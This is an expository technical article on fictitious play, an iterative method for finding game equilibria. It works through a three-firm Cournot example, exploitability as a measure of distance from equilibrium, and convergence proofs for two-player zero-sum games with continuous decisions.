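# Fictitious play in games with continuous decisions and constraints

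## Best responses, averages and ways of taking turns

Fictitious play is an iterative method for finding an equilibrium of a game, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In each round, every player works out the best reply to what the others have done so far and adds it to the record of play. George W. Brown proposed the method in a 1949 RAND Corporation report as a way to solve large two-player games with little computation. His players chose from a finite list of options. Later authors extended the method to games in which each player chooses a quantity from a continuous range, within limits, as a firm does when it decides how much to produce within its capacity.

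A player choosing from a short list can find the best reply by trying every option, but a player choosing from a range has to solve an optimization problem, which may be easy or very hard. In a range, the average of two choices is also a possible choice. The average of 20 tonnes and 40 tonnes is 30 tonnes, which is a valid output, whereas the average of "rock" and "paper" is not a move. Authors also use the name "fictitious play" for procedures that treat the past differently. Some reply to the opponents' most recent choices, some to the average of their choices and some to the full record, and one procedure can solve a game in which another cycles.

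### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the decisions open to each of them, and payoffs. A *decision* is the number or vector that a player chooses, which many authors call a "strategy" or "action". A player's *feasible set* contains every decision that the player's constraints allow. A player's *payoff* is the number the player receives for each combination of decisions, and every player prefers a higher payoff.

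Three firms make a game small enough to work by hand. They sell the same product at a price of 130 minus their total output. Each unit costs 10 to make, and no firm can make more than 60, so each feasible set is the interval from 0 to 60. If firm $i$ makes $q_i$ while the other two together make $S_i$, its profit is

$$u_i = (130 - q_i - S_i)\,q_i - 10\,q_i = (120 - S_i - q_i)\,q_i .$$

Economists call this kind of contest a Cournot game, after Augustin Cournot, who analysed the two-firm case. Each firm's limit of 60 stays the same whatever the other firms do. With a cap on the three firms' total output, how much each firm could produce would depend on the others.

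A *best response* is a feasible decision that gives a player the highest payoff against given decisions of the others. For a fixed $S_i$ the profit is a downward-bending parabola in $q_i$. Its slope, $120 - S_i - 2q_i$, reaches zero at

$$b_i = \frac{120 - S_i}{2},$$

and that is the best response, kept between 0 and 60. A firm whose rivals make nothing should make 60, and a firm whose rivals make 120 should make nothing.

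In a *Nash equilibrium* every player's decision is a best response to the decisions of all the others. Here each firm's condition, $2q_i = 120 - S_i$, rearranges to $q_i = 120 - Q$, where $Q$ is total output. The right-hand side is the same for all three firms, so each produces the same amount, 30. The price is then 40 and each firm earns 900. If each produced 20 instead, each would earn 1,200. But a firm's best response to two rivals making 20 is to make 40 and earn 1,600, so an agreement on 20 would not hold unless something enforced it.

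Players may also randomize. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's feasible decisions, such as a coin toss between making 0 and making 60. A player who faces a mixed strategy compares expected payoffs. Perkins and Leslie (2014), in *Stochastic fictitious play with continuous action sets*, give the general definition for a continuous range, in which a mixed strategy is a probability measure on the feasible set and the expected payoff is the integral of the payoff over all the players' measures. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no equilibrium without randomizing, because each player can beat any fixed move the other settles on.

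One more quantity measures how far a set of decisions is from equilibrium. *Exploitability* is the sum, over all players, of what each could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay where they are:

$$E(x) = \sum_i \Big[ \max_{z \in X_i} u_i(z, x_{-i}) - u_i(x) \Big].$$

Here $X_i$ is player $i$'s feasible set, $x$ contains all players' decisions and $x_{-i}$ contains the decisions of the other players. No term can be negative, and the sum is zero exactly at an equilibrium. In the three-firm game, $120 - S_i = 2b_i$, so firm $i$'s profit is $b_i^2 - (q_i - b_i)^2$ and its possible gain is the square of its distance from its best response.

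### Latest decision, mean or whole record

Write $x_i^t$ for player $i$'s decision in round $t$ and $BR_i$ for the set of player $i$'s best responses. In *sequential best response* the players take turns, and each replies to the latest decisions of the others:

$$x_i^{t+1} \in BR_i\big(x_1^{t+1}, \dots, x_{i-1}^{t+1},\, x_{i+1}^{t}, \dots, x_n^{t}\big).$$

Player $i$ replies to the current round's decisions of players earlier in the order and the previous round's decisions of players later in the order, without any averaging. Numerical analysts call this the Gauss-Seidel method, after a classical scheme for solving linear equations. In the three-firm game it is exactly that scheme, because the best responses are linear.

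*Averaged-decision fictitious play* keeps the arithmetic mean $\bar{x}_j^t$ of each player's decisions so far. In its simultaneous form all players reply to the same means, and each mean then moves a little way toward the new decision:

$$x_i^{t+1} \in BR_i(\bar{x}_{-i}^{t}), \qquad \bar{x}_i^{t+1} = \bar{x}_i^{t} + \frac{1}{t+1}\big(x_i^{t+1} - \bar{x}_i^{t}\big).$$

The weight on the newest decision shrinks from a half to a third to a quarter and so on. Hofbauer and Sorin (2006), in *Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Zero-Sum Games*, write the procedure in this form for two players whose feasible sets are convex, meaning that each set contains the straight line between any two of its points. Convexity ensures that an average of feasible decisions is also feasible. But a plant that can run only at 0 or 60 may have an average output of 30, which it cannot produce.

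In *distributional fictitious play* a player keeps the whole record. Each past decision of an opponent receives equal probability, and the player chooses the decision with the highest expected payoff against that distribution:

$$x_i^{t+1} \in \arg\max_{z \in X_i} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu_{-i}^{t}}\big[u_i(z, y)\big],$$

where $\mu_{-i}^t$ is the distribution built from the others' decisions up to round $t$. The bookkeeping is heavier. Averaged-decision play stores one vector per player and a counter, however long the run, while distributional play stores a list that can grow with every round.

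The order in which players move can be chosen separately from how they use past decisions. In simultaneous updating, all players respond to the same past decisions, while in alternating updating, each player also takes into account the response made just before theirs. For example, when players respond to averaged decisions in alternating order, the average that player 2 responds to includes player 1's newest decision.

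### Three runs of the three-firm game

All three firms start at zero output. The table shows two procedures that use only the latest decisions and one that uses averages. Its last column shows the average outputs.

| Round | All reply at once to latest outputs | Firms take turns replying to latest outputs | Averages when all reply at once to averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
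| 1 | 60, 60, 60 | 60, 30, 15 | 30, 30, 30 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 37.5, 33.75, 24.375 | 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 60, 60, 60 | 30.94, 32.34, 28.36 | 30, 30, 30 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 29.65, 31.00, 29.68 | 30, 30, 30 |

When all three firms reply simultaneously to the latest outputs, starting from zero, each makes 60. Each then sees its rivals making 120 in total and makes nothing, and the cycle repeats. If all three make $x$, each replies with $60 - x$, which is as far from 30 as $x$ was, on the other side. Every equal start except 30 therefore cycles forever, and the exploitability of the run in the table stays at 10,800. With two firms, outputs go 60, 30, 45, 37.5 and settle toward 40, the two-firm equilibrium. With four or more firms, the swings widen until they reach the limits on output.

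The three-firm cycle disappears when the firms take turns. The first firm makes 60 units, so the second makes 30, and the third responds to their total of 90 by making 15. In the next round, the first firm's rivals make 45 in total, so it cuts back to 37.5. Exploitability falls from 10,800 at the start to 562.5 after one round, then to about 65, 5.6 and 0.4 after the next three.

The run with averages reaches the equilibrium even sooner, after a single round, but this depends on the equal start. The firms reply to zero with 60, the mean of 0 and 60 is 30, and the best response to two rivals averaging 30 is 30. If the firms start at 60, 0, 0 instead, the replies are 60, 30, 30 and the averages become 60, 15, 15, then 55, 17.5, 17.5 a round later. The averages sum to the equilibrium total of 90 from the first reply onward, but the split between the firms evens out very slowly because each new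 decision has less weight than the one before. After a hundred decisions the first firm's average is still about 34.5. The turn-taking run passes through the same point, 60, 0, 0, after its first move, and by the end of round 4 every firm is within one unit of 30.

### When the mean tells a player enough

Replying to the mean and replying to the whole record sound like different rules, and in general they are. They give the same replies when a player's payoff is linear in the others' decisions, apart from terms the player cannot affect. Suppose the payoff has the form

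$$u_i(x_i, x_{-i}) = f(x_i) + g(x_i)\cdot x_{-i} + h(x_{-i}).$$

When we take the expectation over any distribution of the others' decisions, the first term does not change. The second becomes $g(x_i)$ times the mean of $x_{-i}$, because it is linear in $x_{-i}$. The third becomes a number that does not depend on $x_i$, so it drops out when we compare player $i$'s possible decisions. The comparison therefore depends on the distribution only through its mean, even if $h$ is nonlinear.

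The three-firm profit fits this form, with $f(q_i) = (120 - q_i)q_i$ and $g(q_i) = -q_i$. Yazar (2024), in *Bayesian Fictitious Play in Oligopoly*, likewise observes that, with any number of firms and linear demand, a firm that tabulates every past output of its rivals ends up using only the average.

Small changes to the game break the equivalence. Taken literally, the price formula gives −50 when all three firms make 60. Suppose the price cannot fall below zero. Against any single known output of its rivals up to 120, a firm's best response is the same as before, because a firm that replies optimally never drives the price below its cost of 10. Against a record, the answer changes. After one round of the run from zero, a firm's rivals have made 0 once and 120 once, for a mean of 60, and the best response to 60 is 30. But a firm that makes more than 10 units and weighs the two past rounds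 separately expects

$$\tfrac12(120 - q)\,q + \tfrac12(-10\,q) = \tfrac12(110 - q)\,q,$$

which is highest at $q = 55$. In the crowded round the price sits at zero, so each extra unit loses only its cost of 10 and no longer drags the price further down. Averaged-decision play has therefore reached the equilibrium while distributional play has each firm making 55.

Attitudes to risk have a similar effect. In Yazar's model, firms dislike uncertain profits and subtract from expected profit a penalty proportional to the variance of profit. Applying this penalty to the three-firm game without the price floor gives a best response of $(120 - m)/(2 + 2\rho V)$, where $m$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of the rivals' total output and $\rho$ is the weight on the penalty. If two records have the same mean, the best response to the more scattered one is a smaller output.

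With three or more players, a payoff may contain the product of two opponents' decisions. Perkins and Leslie treat the beliefs about each opponent as independent, so the expected product equals the product of the means, and each opponent's mean decision is still enough to find a best response. A player who instead records which decisions occurred together can get a different best response.

### Brown's alternating scheme and what replaced it

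In Brown's original scheme for fictitious play, the players take turns, whereas most textbook accounts have them all reply at once. In a RAND note of October 1949, *Notes on the Solution of Linear Systems Involving Inequalities*, Brown (1949) considered zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, with a table giving the payment for each pair of options. He imagined a statistician who knows no game theory and must play the same game repeatedly. Such a person might reasonably choose whatever does best against the mixture of the opponent's past plays. Brown then had two such statisticians play each other, choosing alternately "for calculation purposes". Player 1 picks an option, perhaps arbitrarily. Player 2 replies to it, player 1 replies to player 2's option, player 2 replies to the even mixture of player 1's two options so far, and so on.

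Brown wanted a method that needed little computation. The work in each step grows only in proportion to the number of rows and columns of the table, and staff at the Harvard Computation Laboratory estimated that their Mark III machine could run 1,000 steps on a 40-by-40 game in under an hour. At the time Brown could prove little about the method except that if it converges, it converges to a solution. He conjectured that it does converge, and had a worksheet of 25 steps on a small game.

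Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, traced how simultaneous updating replaced alternating updating. Brown described the alternating version in a RAND report of April 1949, which mentioned simultaneous updating only as a minor variant, and again in the 1951 book chapter that most authors cite. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, presented the simultaneous version first, gave the alternating one as an alternative, and proved that both converge in finite two-player zero-sum games. Two standard books of the 1950s, one by Luce and Raiffa and one by Karlin, described only the alternating version. Miyazawa in 1961 and Shapley in 1964 then used simultaneous updating, Shapley explicitly for simplicity, and Berger knew of no later research that mentioned the alternating version. Simultaneous updating is appealing because it treats the players symmetrically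 and shortens the algebra.

Berger considered finite two-player games with an *ordinal potential*, a function of both players' options that rises exactly when a player who moves alone gains. He excluded games in which a player is indifferent between two options against a fixed option of the opponent. For the remaining games, he proved in a few lines that alternating play always ends in an equilibrium. Suppose a player switches from option A to option B. A was best against the opponent's old record and B is best against the new one. The two records differ only by the opponent's latest move, so B must do at least as well as A against that move, and strictly better because ties are excluded. When players alternate, that move is what the opponent is currently playing, so every switch raises the potential. There are finitely many pairs of options, so the potential can rise only finitely many times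 and the switching must stop.

The argument fails when both players can switch at once. Berger illustrates this with a game in which two players want to match but start out mismatched. Each switches to the other's option, so they are mismatched again. The three firms that flood and abandon the market together have the same problem. Berger conjectured that simultaneous play still converges in almost all games of this class, but left the question open.

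Alternation is still used in some teaching and computing. The UCLA lecture notes *Approximating the Solution* present it as the standard method and describe the simultaneous form as a common modification that is "not as fast". Robinson also found that alternation seemed faster in numerical examples, but neither the notes nor her paper proves that it is.

### One name, several procedures

In recent work on finite games, "fictitious play" usually means that players reply simultaneously to the record of play. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines it this way, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) presents it as a small modification of plain best-response sequences, in which each player responds to the opponent's average strategy instead of the last one. The average is taken over probabilities, so a player who has chosen rock six times in ten has the average strategy "rock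 with probability 0.6". Expected payoffs are linear in these probabilities, so averaged-decision and distributional play coincide in finite games.

When decisions are continuous, replying to the average of past decisions can differ from replying to their distribution, and authors disagree about which procedure to call fictitious play. Hofbauer and Sorin use the name without qualification for replies to the average, as does *A closed-measure approach to stochastic approximation* (2021), which extends the definition to any number of players with convex feasible sets. Perkins and Leslie call Hofbauer and Sorin's procedure only "fictitious play-like" because players reply to an average action and not to the distribution of actions.

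Perkins and Leslie study a randomized version of distributional play. A player computes the expected payoff $u$ of every decision against the record, then draws a decision at random with probability density proportional to $\exp(u/\eta)$, where $\eta$ sets how noisy the choice is. In the three-firm game, the player draws from a normal distribution centred on the best response with variance $\eta/2$, truncated to the interval from 0 to 60. As $\eta$ shrinks, the draws concentrate around the best response.

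Machine-learning researchers loosen the definition in another way. *DiffFP* (2025), which trains agents for environments with continuous actions, keeps the averaging but accepts approximate best responses, because exact ones are hard to compute there. *Cournot Learning* (2005), an entry in an online game theory glossary, goes further and treats replying to a competitor's previous action as "an extreme form of fictitious play". By that definition, the first two runs in the table above would both be fictitious play. However, they do not use averages as Brown's scheme does, so a convergence proof for replies to averages does not cover them.

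### Checking a candidate answer

Exploitability can test any candidate answer, whether it comes from a long run or a guess. The test first checks that each decision lies in its feasible set. It then calculates how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay fixed, and adds up these gains. Suppose the proposed outputs for the three firms are 35, 30 and 25. The first firm's rivals make 55 in total, so its best response is 32.5, which would raise its profit from 1,050 to 1,056.25. The second firm is already at its best response. The third should make 27.5 and would also gain 6.25. Exploitability is therefore 12.5, and no firm can gain more than that by moving alone.

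In averaged-decision play, small movements from round to round are no evidence of convergence, because each new decision has weight $1/(t+1)$ and the averages always slow down. In the run from 60, 0, 0, the first firm's average moves by only about 0.02 at the hundredth decision, while it is still 4.5 units from equilibrium. Exploitability, which is about 7.6 at that point, would not fall to zero just because the steps had become tiny. However, it measures payoffs, not distance from equilibrium. The first firm is 15 per cent away from its equilibrium output but could gain only about half a per cent in profit by moving, since profit is nearly flat around its peak.

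In a two-player zero-sum game, player 1's possible gain is the most that player 1 could obtain against player 2's current decision, minus the current payoff. Player 2's possible gain is the current payoff minus the least to which player 2 could hold player 1. When the two gains are added, the current payoff cancels, leaving the gap between an upper and a lower bound on the value of the game, which is the amount that player 1 can guarantee with best play. Brown computed both bounds at every step. *Approximating the Solution* works through a three-by-three game whose value is 0.5. After 13 steps the best lower bound is 5/13, about 0.385, and the best upper bound is 0.5, which locates the value to within 0.12. The bounds do not improve steadily, and the lower one falls from 0.286 at step 7 to 0.111 at step 9, so it is better to keep the best pair of strategies found so far than the last pair.

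All of this depends on solving each player's problem to its global optimum. This is easy in the three-firm game because the profit curve has a single peak and the feasible set is an interval. It becomes harder if each firm pays 1,000 to open its plant and nothing if it stays shut. Firms producing 30 each would then lose 100 apiece. A solver that searches only near the current decision would try 29 and 31, find both worse, and report that no firm can gain, which gives an exploitability of zero. The true figure is 300, since each firm could save 100 by shutting down. In the new game's equilibria, either one firm produces 60 while the other two stay shut, or two firms produce 40 each while the third stays shut.

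A search that misses a player's best response finds too small a gain, so the computed exploitability can only be too low. The same holds when a learning algorithm supplies approximate best responses. This error can be avoided if each payoff is concave in the player's own decision (it never bends upward) and each feasible set is convex, because a local optimum is then a global one. Another safeguard is a solver that proves its answer is optimal. *Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving* (2024) describes an extension of fictitious play by Ganzfried that needs such a solver as a subroutine. Ganzfried applied it to a continuous Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide limited forces among several battlefields. Each best response required solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers for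 these programs also report an upper bound on the payoff of any feasible decision. Subtracting a player's current payoff from that bound gives an upper limit on the possible gain, even when the solver stops early.

A mixed strategy's expected payoff is an average of the expected payoffs of the decisions in it, so some single decision always does at least as well. To test a candidate equilibrium in which players randomize, it is enough to search each player's feasible set for the decision with the highest expected payoff against the others' mixed strategies.

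## Proofs of convergence for two players with opposed interests

Exploitability measures how good a single candidate answer is. A convergence proof shows that a procedure drives exploitability to zero from any start if it runs long enough. The oldest such proofs concern two-player zero-sum games, and most of their arguments fail with more than two players. In these games, player 2 pays player 1 the amount $U(x,y)$. Player 1 chooses $x$ to make $U$ large, and player 2 chooses $y$ to make it small.

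### From a finite table to a continuous range

Robinson's proof is for a finite table of payments. Each player keeps a score for every option. Player 1's score for a row is the total it would have earned against player 2's past columns, and player 2's score for a column is the total it would have cost against player 1's past rows. In each round, player 1 picks the row with the highest score and player 2 picks the column with the lowest. After $t$ rounds, player 2's lowest score divided by $t$ is a lower bound on the value of the game, and player 1's highest score divided by $t$ is an upper bound. The theorem follows if the gap between these two scores grows more slowly than $t$.

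Her argument is an induction on the size of the table. The theorem is trivial for a table with one row and one column. For a larger table, she assumes the theorem holds for every table obtained by deleting rows or columns, and fixes a tolerance $\varepsilon$. She then divides the run into blocks of $t^*$ rounds, with $t^*$ large enough that the gap in each smaller game after $t^*$ rounds is below $\tfrac12\varepsilon t^*$. If some row or column never has the best score during a block, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, so the gap grows by less than $\tfrac12\varepsilon t^*$ during that block. Otherwise, every row and every column has the best score at some moment in the block. No score can change by more than $a$ per round, where $a$ is the largest payment in the table, so the scores cannot be far apart at the end of the block, and the gap is then at most $4at^*$, whatever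 happened before the block.

A block in which every option takes its turn therefore limits the gap regardless of what happened earlier, and later blocks add to it only slowly. After $t$ rounds the gap is below $4at^* + \tfrac12\varepsilon t$, which is at most $\varepsilon t$ once $t$ reaches $8at^*/\varepsilon$. The proof works for any tie-breaking rule.

*Fictitious play for continuous games* (Danskin, 1954) proves convergence for continuous payoffs over compact sets (closed and bounded ones, in finite dimensions). The proof closely follows Robinson's, but her induction removes one option at a time, which cannot exhaust a continuous range. Danskin could adapt the argument because compactness and continuity let us divide each feasible set into finitely many patches within which the payoff hardly varies. The theorem concerns distributional fictitious play and does not require concavity.

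RAND published several short notes on this result. *An Extension of the Brown-Robinson Iterative Process for Finding the Value* proves it for continuous payoffs on the unit square, where each player picks a number between 0 and 1. *Remark on a Theorem of Danskin* adds that the process yields the players' optimal strategies as well as the value of the game.

Computing a best response over a continuous range usually leaves some numerical error. Danskin (1981), in *Fictitious play for continuous games revisited*, extended his theorem to allow inaccurate maximization and minimization. For finite two-player zero-sum games, Leslie and Collins (2004), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, show that play still converges to the set of equilibria if the reply in round $n$ falls short of the best by at most $\varepsilon_n$, where $\varepsilon_n$ tends to zero at any rate. Their result also allows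 weights other than $1/n$ on the newest decision, as long as the weights tend to zero and sum to infinity.

### An argument in continuous time

Hofbauer and Sorin took a different route, for averaged-decision fictitious play. They assume that the feasible sets $X$ and $Y$ are compact and convex, and that $U$ is continuous, concave in $x$ and convex in $y$. Each player's own payoff is therefore concave in their own decision, since player 2 receives $-U$. They define

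$$A(y)=\max_{x\in X}U(x,y),\qquad B(x)=\min_{y\in Y}U(x,y),\qquad V(x,y)=A(y)-B(x).$$

$A(y)$ is the highest payoff player 1 can get against $y$, and $B(x)$ is the lowest payoff player 1 can get from playing $x$. Their difference $V$ is the exploitability of the pair $(x,y)$. The maximum and minimum exist because the decision sets are compact and the payoff function is continuous.

Hofbauer and Sorin replace rounds with continuous time. Each player's average moves at every moment toward a best response to the other's:

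$$\dot x\in BR_1(y)-x,\qquad \dot y\in BR_2(x)-y .$$

The dot denotes a rate of change. Because the feasible sets are convex, each average stays feasible as it moves. Concavity makes the set of best responses convex, and this convexity is used to prove that a path satisfying these conditions exists from every starting point.

Now follow $V$ along such a path. Let $\alpha$ be the best response toward which $x$ is moving and $\beta$ the one toward which $y$ is moving. When $y$ shifts a little, $A(y)$ changes as if $\alpha$ stayed fixed, since a small adjustment of a maximizer has no first-order effect on the maximum. The same holds for $B(x)$ and $\beta$. Writing $D_yU(\alpha,y)[\beta-y]$ for the slope of $U$ in $y$ along the direction $\beta-y$, and likewise for $x$, we get

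$$\frac{dV}{dt}=D_yU(\alpha,y)[\beta-y]-D_xU(x,\beta)[\alpha-x].$$

Because $U$ is convex in $y$, it lies above its tangent lines in that direction, so the first term is at most $U(\alpha,\beta)-U(\alpha,y)$. Because $U$ is concave in $x$, it lies below its tangent lines, so the second term, with its minus sign, is at most $U(x,\beta)-U(\alpha,\beta)$. When we add the two bounds, $U(\alpha,\beta)$ cancels. This is where the proof depends on the payoffs being opposed, because in other games the two players' versions of that term would differ. Since $U(\alpha,y)=A(y)$ and $U(x,\beta)=B(x)$,

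$$\frac{dV}{dt}\le B(x)-A(y)=-V,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad V(t)\le e^{-t}V(0).$$

$A$ and $B$ may have kinks, so the inequality holds at almost every moment instead of every moment, which is enough.

For example, let $U=xy$ with both decisions between −1 and 1. The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$, and $A(y)=|y|$ and $B(x)=-|x|$, so $V=|x|+|y|$. When both averages are positive, player 1's average moves toward 1 and player 2's toward −1. The rate of change of $V$ is then $(1-x)+(-1-y)=-(x+y)=-V$. Player 1's average moves away from equilibrium for a while, but player 2's approaches it faster, and the path spirals inward.

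The argument does not assume that the game has a value. $V$ can fall to zero only if the largest payoff player 1 can guarantee equals the smallest cap player 2 can impose, so Hofbauer and Sorin's convergence proof also proves the minimax theorem. RAND's *Another Proof of the Minmax Theorem for Continuous Payoff* had already derived the theorem for continuous games from the convergence of the Brown-Robinson process. The minimax theorem also holds when payoffs are only quasiconcave, which allows a payoff to rise to a peak and fall away without bending downward throughout. The convergence proof does not cover this case because its tangent-line steps need full concavity.

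### Back to rounds

Write $P$ and $Q$ for the two players' averages in fictitious play, where the weight on the newest decision shrinks from round to round. The continuous counterpart is $\dot P\in\frac1t[BR_1(Q)-P]$, and likewise for $Q$. This has the same direction of motion as before but slows down as time passes. Setting $x(s)=P(e^s)$ removes the slowdown. By the chain rule $\dot x=e^s\dot P(e^s)$, and the factor $e^s$ cancels the $1/t$, so $x$ and $y$ follow the earlier system. The bound $e^{-s}$ becomes $1/t$:

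$$V(P(t),Q(t))\le \frac{V(P(1),Q(1))}{t}.$$

Brown sketched a continuous-time argument for finite games, and Harris gave the standard formal proof in 1998. *Continuous fictitious play in zero-sum games* later gave a shorter one. The $1/t$ rate holds in continuous time, but convergence can be slower in discrete rounds, as *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) proved for finite games.

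Hofbauer and Sorin still had to show that the discrete procedure converges. They treat each round as a short straight step along the continuous path, of length $1/(n+1)$. These lengths shrink to zero, but their sum grows without limit, roughly like the logarithm of the number of rounds. For any tolerance, the bound on $V$ gives a length of time $T$ within which every continuous path comes within that tolerance of equilibrium. Compactness allows the same $T$ to work for every starting point in the feasible sets. Late in the run, the steps are so short that the discrete averages stay close to some continuous path throughout a stretch of length $T$, so they are near equilibrium at the end of it. Since this applies to every sufficiently late round, the averages stay near equilibrium.

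The same approximation shows that the average payment over the actual rounds tends to the value of the game. In the game $U=xy$, both players nearly always choose 1 or −1, so nearly every payment is 1 or −1, but the average payment tends to zero.

Convergence depends on the steps shrinking. If a player discounts the past, counting each decision $\rho$ times as much as the one after it, with $\rho$ slightly below 1, the weight on the newest decision levels off near $1-\rho$. Hofbauer and Sorin prove that the averages then enter and stay in a neighbourhood of the equilibrium set, which we can make as small as we like by taking $\rho$ close enough to 1, but that in general they do not reach the set itself. In the game $U=xy$ with $\rho=0.9$, the averages can settle into a cycle of 16 rounds in which each swings between about −0.40 and 0.40. With $\rho=0.99$, they can settle into a similar cycle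 of 56 rounds, swinging between about −0.14 and 0.14. Leslie and Collins avoid the problem by giving recent decisions more weight while still letting the weight on the newest shrink, for example as $1/\sqrt n$.

### When the average is the wrong answer

When the payoff is $U=(x-y)^2$ and both decisions are again between −1 and 1, player 1 wants to be far from player 2, and player 2 wants to be close. No pair of fixed decisions is an equilibrium, because player 2 would move to $y=x$ and player 1 would then move away. In the equilibrium, player 1 chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability, player 2 chooses 0, and the expected payoff is 1.

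The payoff $x^2-2xy+y^2$ is convex in $x$, where Hofbauer and Sorin require concavity. But its only term involving both players is linear in each decision, so averaged-decision and distributional play produce the same run. Player 2 replies with player 1's mean. Player 1 replies with −1 if player 2's mean is positive and 1 if negative. Suppose both start at 1 and reply simultaneously.

| Round | Mean of player 1's decisions | Mean of player 2's decisions | Exploitability of the two means | Exploitability of the two records |
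|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | −0.60 | 0.23 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| 10 | −0.20 | −0.16 | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 1.03 | 0.41 |

Both means tend to zero. Dropping the term $x^2$ from the payoff leaves $y^2-2xy$, which is linear in $x$ and convex in $y$, so Hofbauer and Sorin's theorem applies to the altered game, whose only equilibrium is $(0,0)$. Player 1's best replies in the original game are still best replies in the altered one, because they are always −1 or 1 and $x^2$ equals 1 at both. Player 2's replies never depended on $x^2$. Every run of the original game is therefore also a run of the altered game, so the means converge to $(0,0)$.

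In the original game, $(0,0)$ is not an equilibrium, because the payment there is 0 and player 1 could raise it to 1 by moving to either end. The exploitability of the two means is $(1+|\bar y|)^2$, where $\bar y$ is player 2's mean, so it is always at least 1. Each player's record, treated as a mixed strategy, does converge to the equilibrium, in line with Danskin's theorem. Player 1 chooses only −1 and 1, and if those choices average to 0, each must make up half of the record in the limit. Player 2's choices tend to 0.

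We can check separately for each player whether the mean decision can replace the record of past decisions. Suppose player 1's record guarantees an average payoff of at least $c$ whatever player 2 does. If $U$ is concave in $x$, then for every $y$ the payoff at the mean decision is at least the mean payoff over the record, so the mean decision also guarantees $c$. For player 2, the same argument requires $U$ to be convex in $y$. Here $U$ is convex in $y$, and player 2's mean of 0 is optimal. But $U$ is not concave in $x$, and player 1 has to use the coin toss. The mean must also be a feasible decision.

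When a payoff is not concave-convex and the replies depend on more than the means, Danskin's theorem covers only distributional play, and Hofbauer and Sorin's theorem covers neither procedure.

### Replies with a random element

Perkins and Leslie proved convergence for their version of distributional play with noisy replies. They assume that each player chooses a single number from a closed interval and that payoffs are bounded and Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the decisions changes the payoff by at most a fixed multiple of its size. The payoffs need not be concave. In a two-player zero-sum game, the records converge with probability one to the set of *logit equilibria*, in which each player's mixed strategy is the noisy reply to the other's.

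Perkins and Leslie's proof follows the same plan as Hofbauer and Sorin's, with whole probability distributions in place of averages. In continuous time, each distribution moves toward the noisy reply to the other, and they show that this motion converges to the logit equilibria from every start. In discrete rounds, a player adds to the record one decision drawn from a distribution, not the distribution itself. The difference between the two is random with mean zero, and these errors average out as the weight on each new draw shrinks.

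Most of the technical work is in defining what it means for two distributions on a continuous range to be close. A record of past play consists of isolated points, while a noisy reply spreads its probability smoothly, so a measure that compares the probability of every set would always put them as far apart as possible. Perkins and Leslie therefore prove weak convergence, under which the average of any continuous function over the record approaches its average over the limit. They write in their introduction that there are few results for continuous decisions in discrete rounds, and they do not mention Danskin's theorem on exact replies.

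A logit equilibrium is approximately a Nash equilibrium, and how close it is depends on the noise parameter $\eta$. In the logit equilibrium of the game $(x-y)^2$, player 2's decisions follow a bell curve around 0 with variance of about $\eta/2$, and player 1's cluster near −1 and 1. With $\eta=0.02$, player 2's standard deviation is about 0.1 and the exploitability is about 0.03. Perkins and Leslie keep $\eta$ fixed, but Leslie and Collins show that in finite games the noise can fade to zero during the run, and play then converges to exact equilibria whenever ordinary fictitious play does.

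The noise also selects among equilibria, as Perkins and Leslie illustrate with the payoff $(x-\tfrac12)(y-\tfrac12)$ on the interval from 0 to 1. This game has infinitely many Nash equilibria. For example, both players can choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, choose 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, or draw uniformly from the whole interval. Only the uniform draw is a logit equilibrium, because every decision earns the same against an opponent whose mean is one half, so the noisy reply is uniform. In Perkins and Leslie's simulation, with $\eta=0.005$ and initial beliefs concentrated at opposite ends of the interval, the records spread out toward the uniform distribution.

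Later work studies the continuous-time motion with an entropy penalty, which favors spread-out distributions and produces the same kind of noisy reply. *Entropic mean-field min-max problems via Best Response flow* (2023) uses exploitability, under the name Nikaidò-Isoda error, to track progress toward equilibrium when the payoff may be nonlinear in the two distributions. *Non-convex entropic mean-field optimization via Best Response flow* (2025) shows that, for a suitable penalty, the motion can converge even when such a payoff is not convex-concave. Both results are for continuous time, so a proof for discrete rounds would still need a step like Hofbauer and Sorin's.

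### Approaching a set without settling at a point

Robinson's theorem and that of Hofbauer and Sorin prove that the distance between the averages and the *set* of equilibria goes to zero. The averages therefore converge to the equilibrium if there is only one, but can keep moving among equilibria if there are many.

Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proved that in some finite games they must. His simplest example has two rows and three columns:

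$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&\tfrac14\\0&1&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}.$$

Player 2's only equilibrium strategy is the third column, which loses a quarter whichever row player 1 picks. Player 1 can play the first row with any probability $p$ from ¼ to ¾, since in that range player 2 would lose at least a quarter with either of the other columns.

Suppose that $p$, now the frequency of the first row in player 1's record, lies inside the range, and that the first row has the better score. Player 2 replies with the third column, which adds the same amount to both rows' scores, so the first row stays ahead, player 1 keeps choosing it, and $p$ rises. Once $p$ passes ¾, player 2 does better with the second column, which adds only to the second row's score. After a few such rounds the second row takes the lead and $p$ starts to fall, all the way to ¼, where the mirror-image sequence makes it rise again. To bring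 the frequency down from ¾ to ¼, player 1 must choose the second row about twice as many times as there have been rounds so far. Each swing therefore roughly triples the length of the run, and the swings never get smaller. Moon's simulation of 10,000 rounds shows this oscillation.

Under the general theorem, player 1's record does not converge to any single point, however the players break ties, if four conditions hold. First, no option of either player is strictly dominated, meaning always worse than some other option or mixture of options. Second, player 1's equilibrium strategies fill a region with positive length, area or volume, such as the interval from ¼ to ¾. Third, each of those strategies gives every row positive probability. Fourth, player 1's initial record lies outside that region or, as is usual, player 1 starts with no record.

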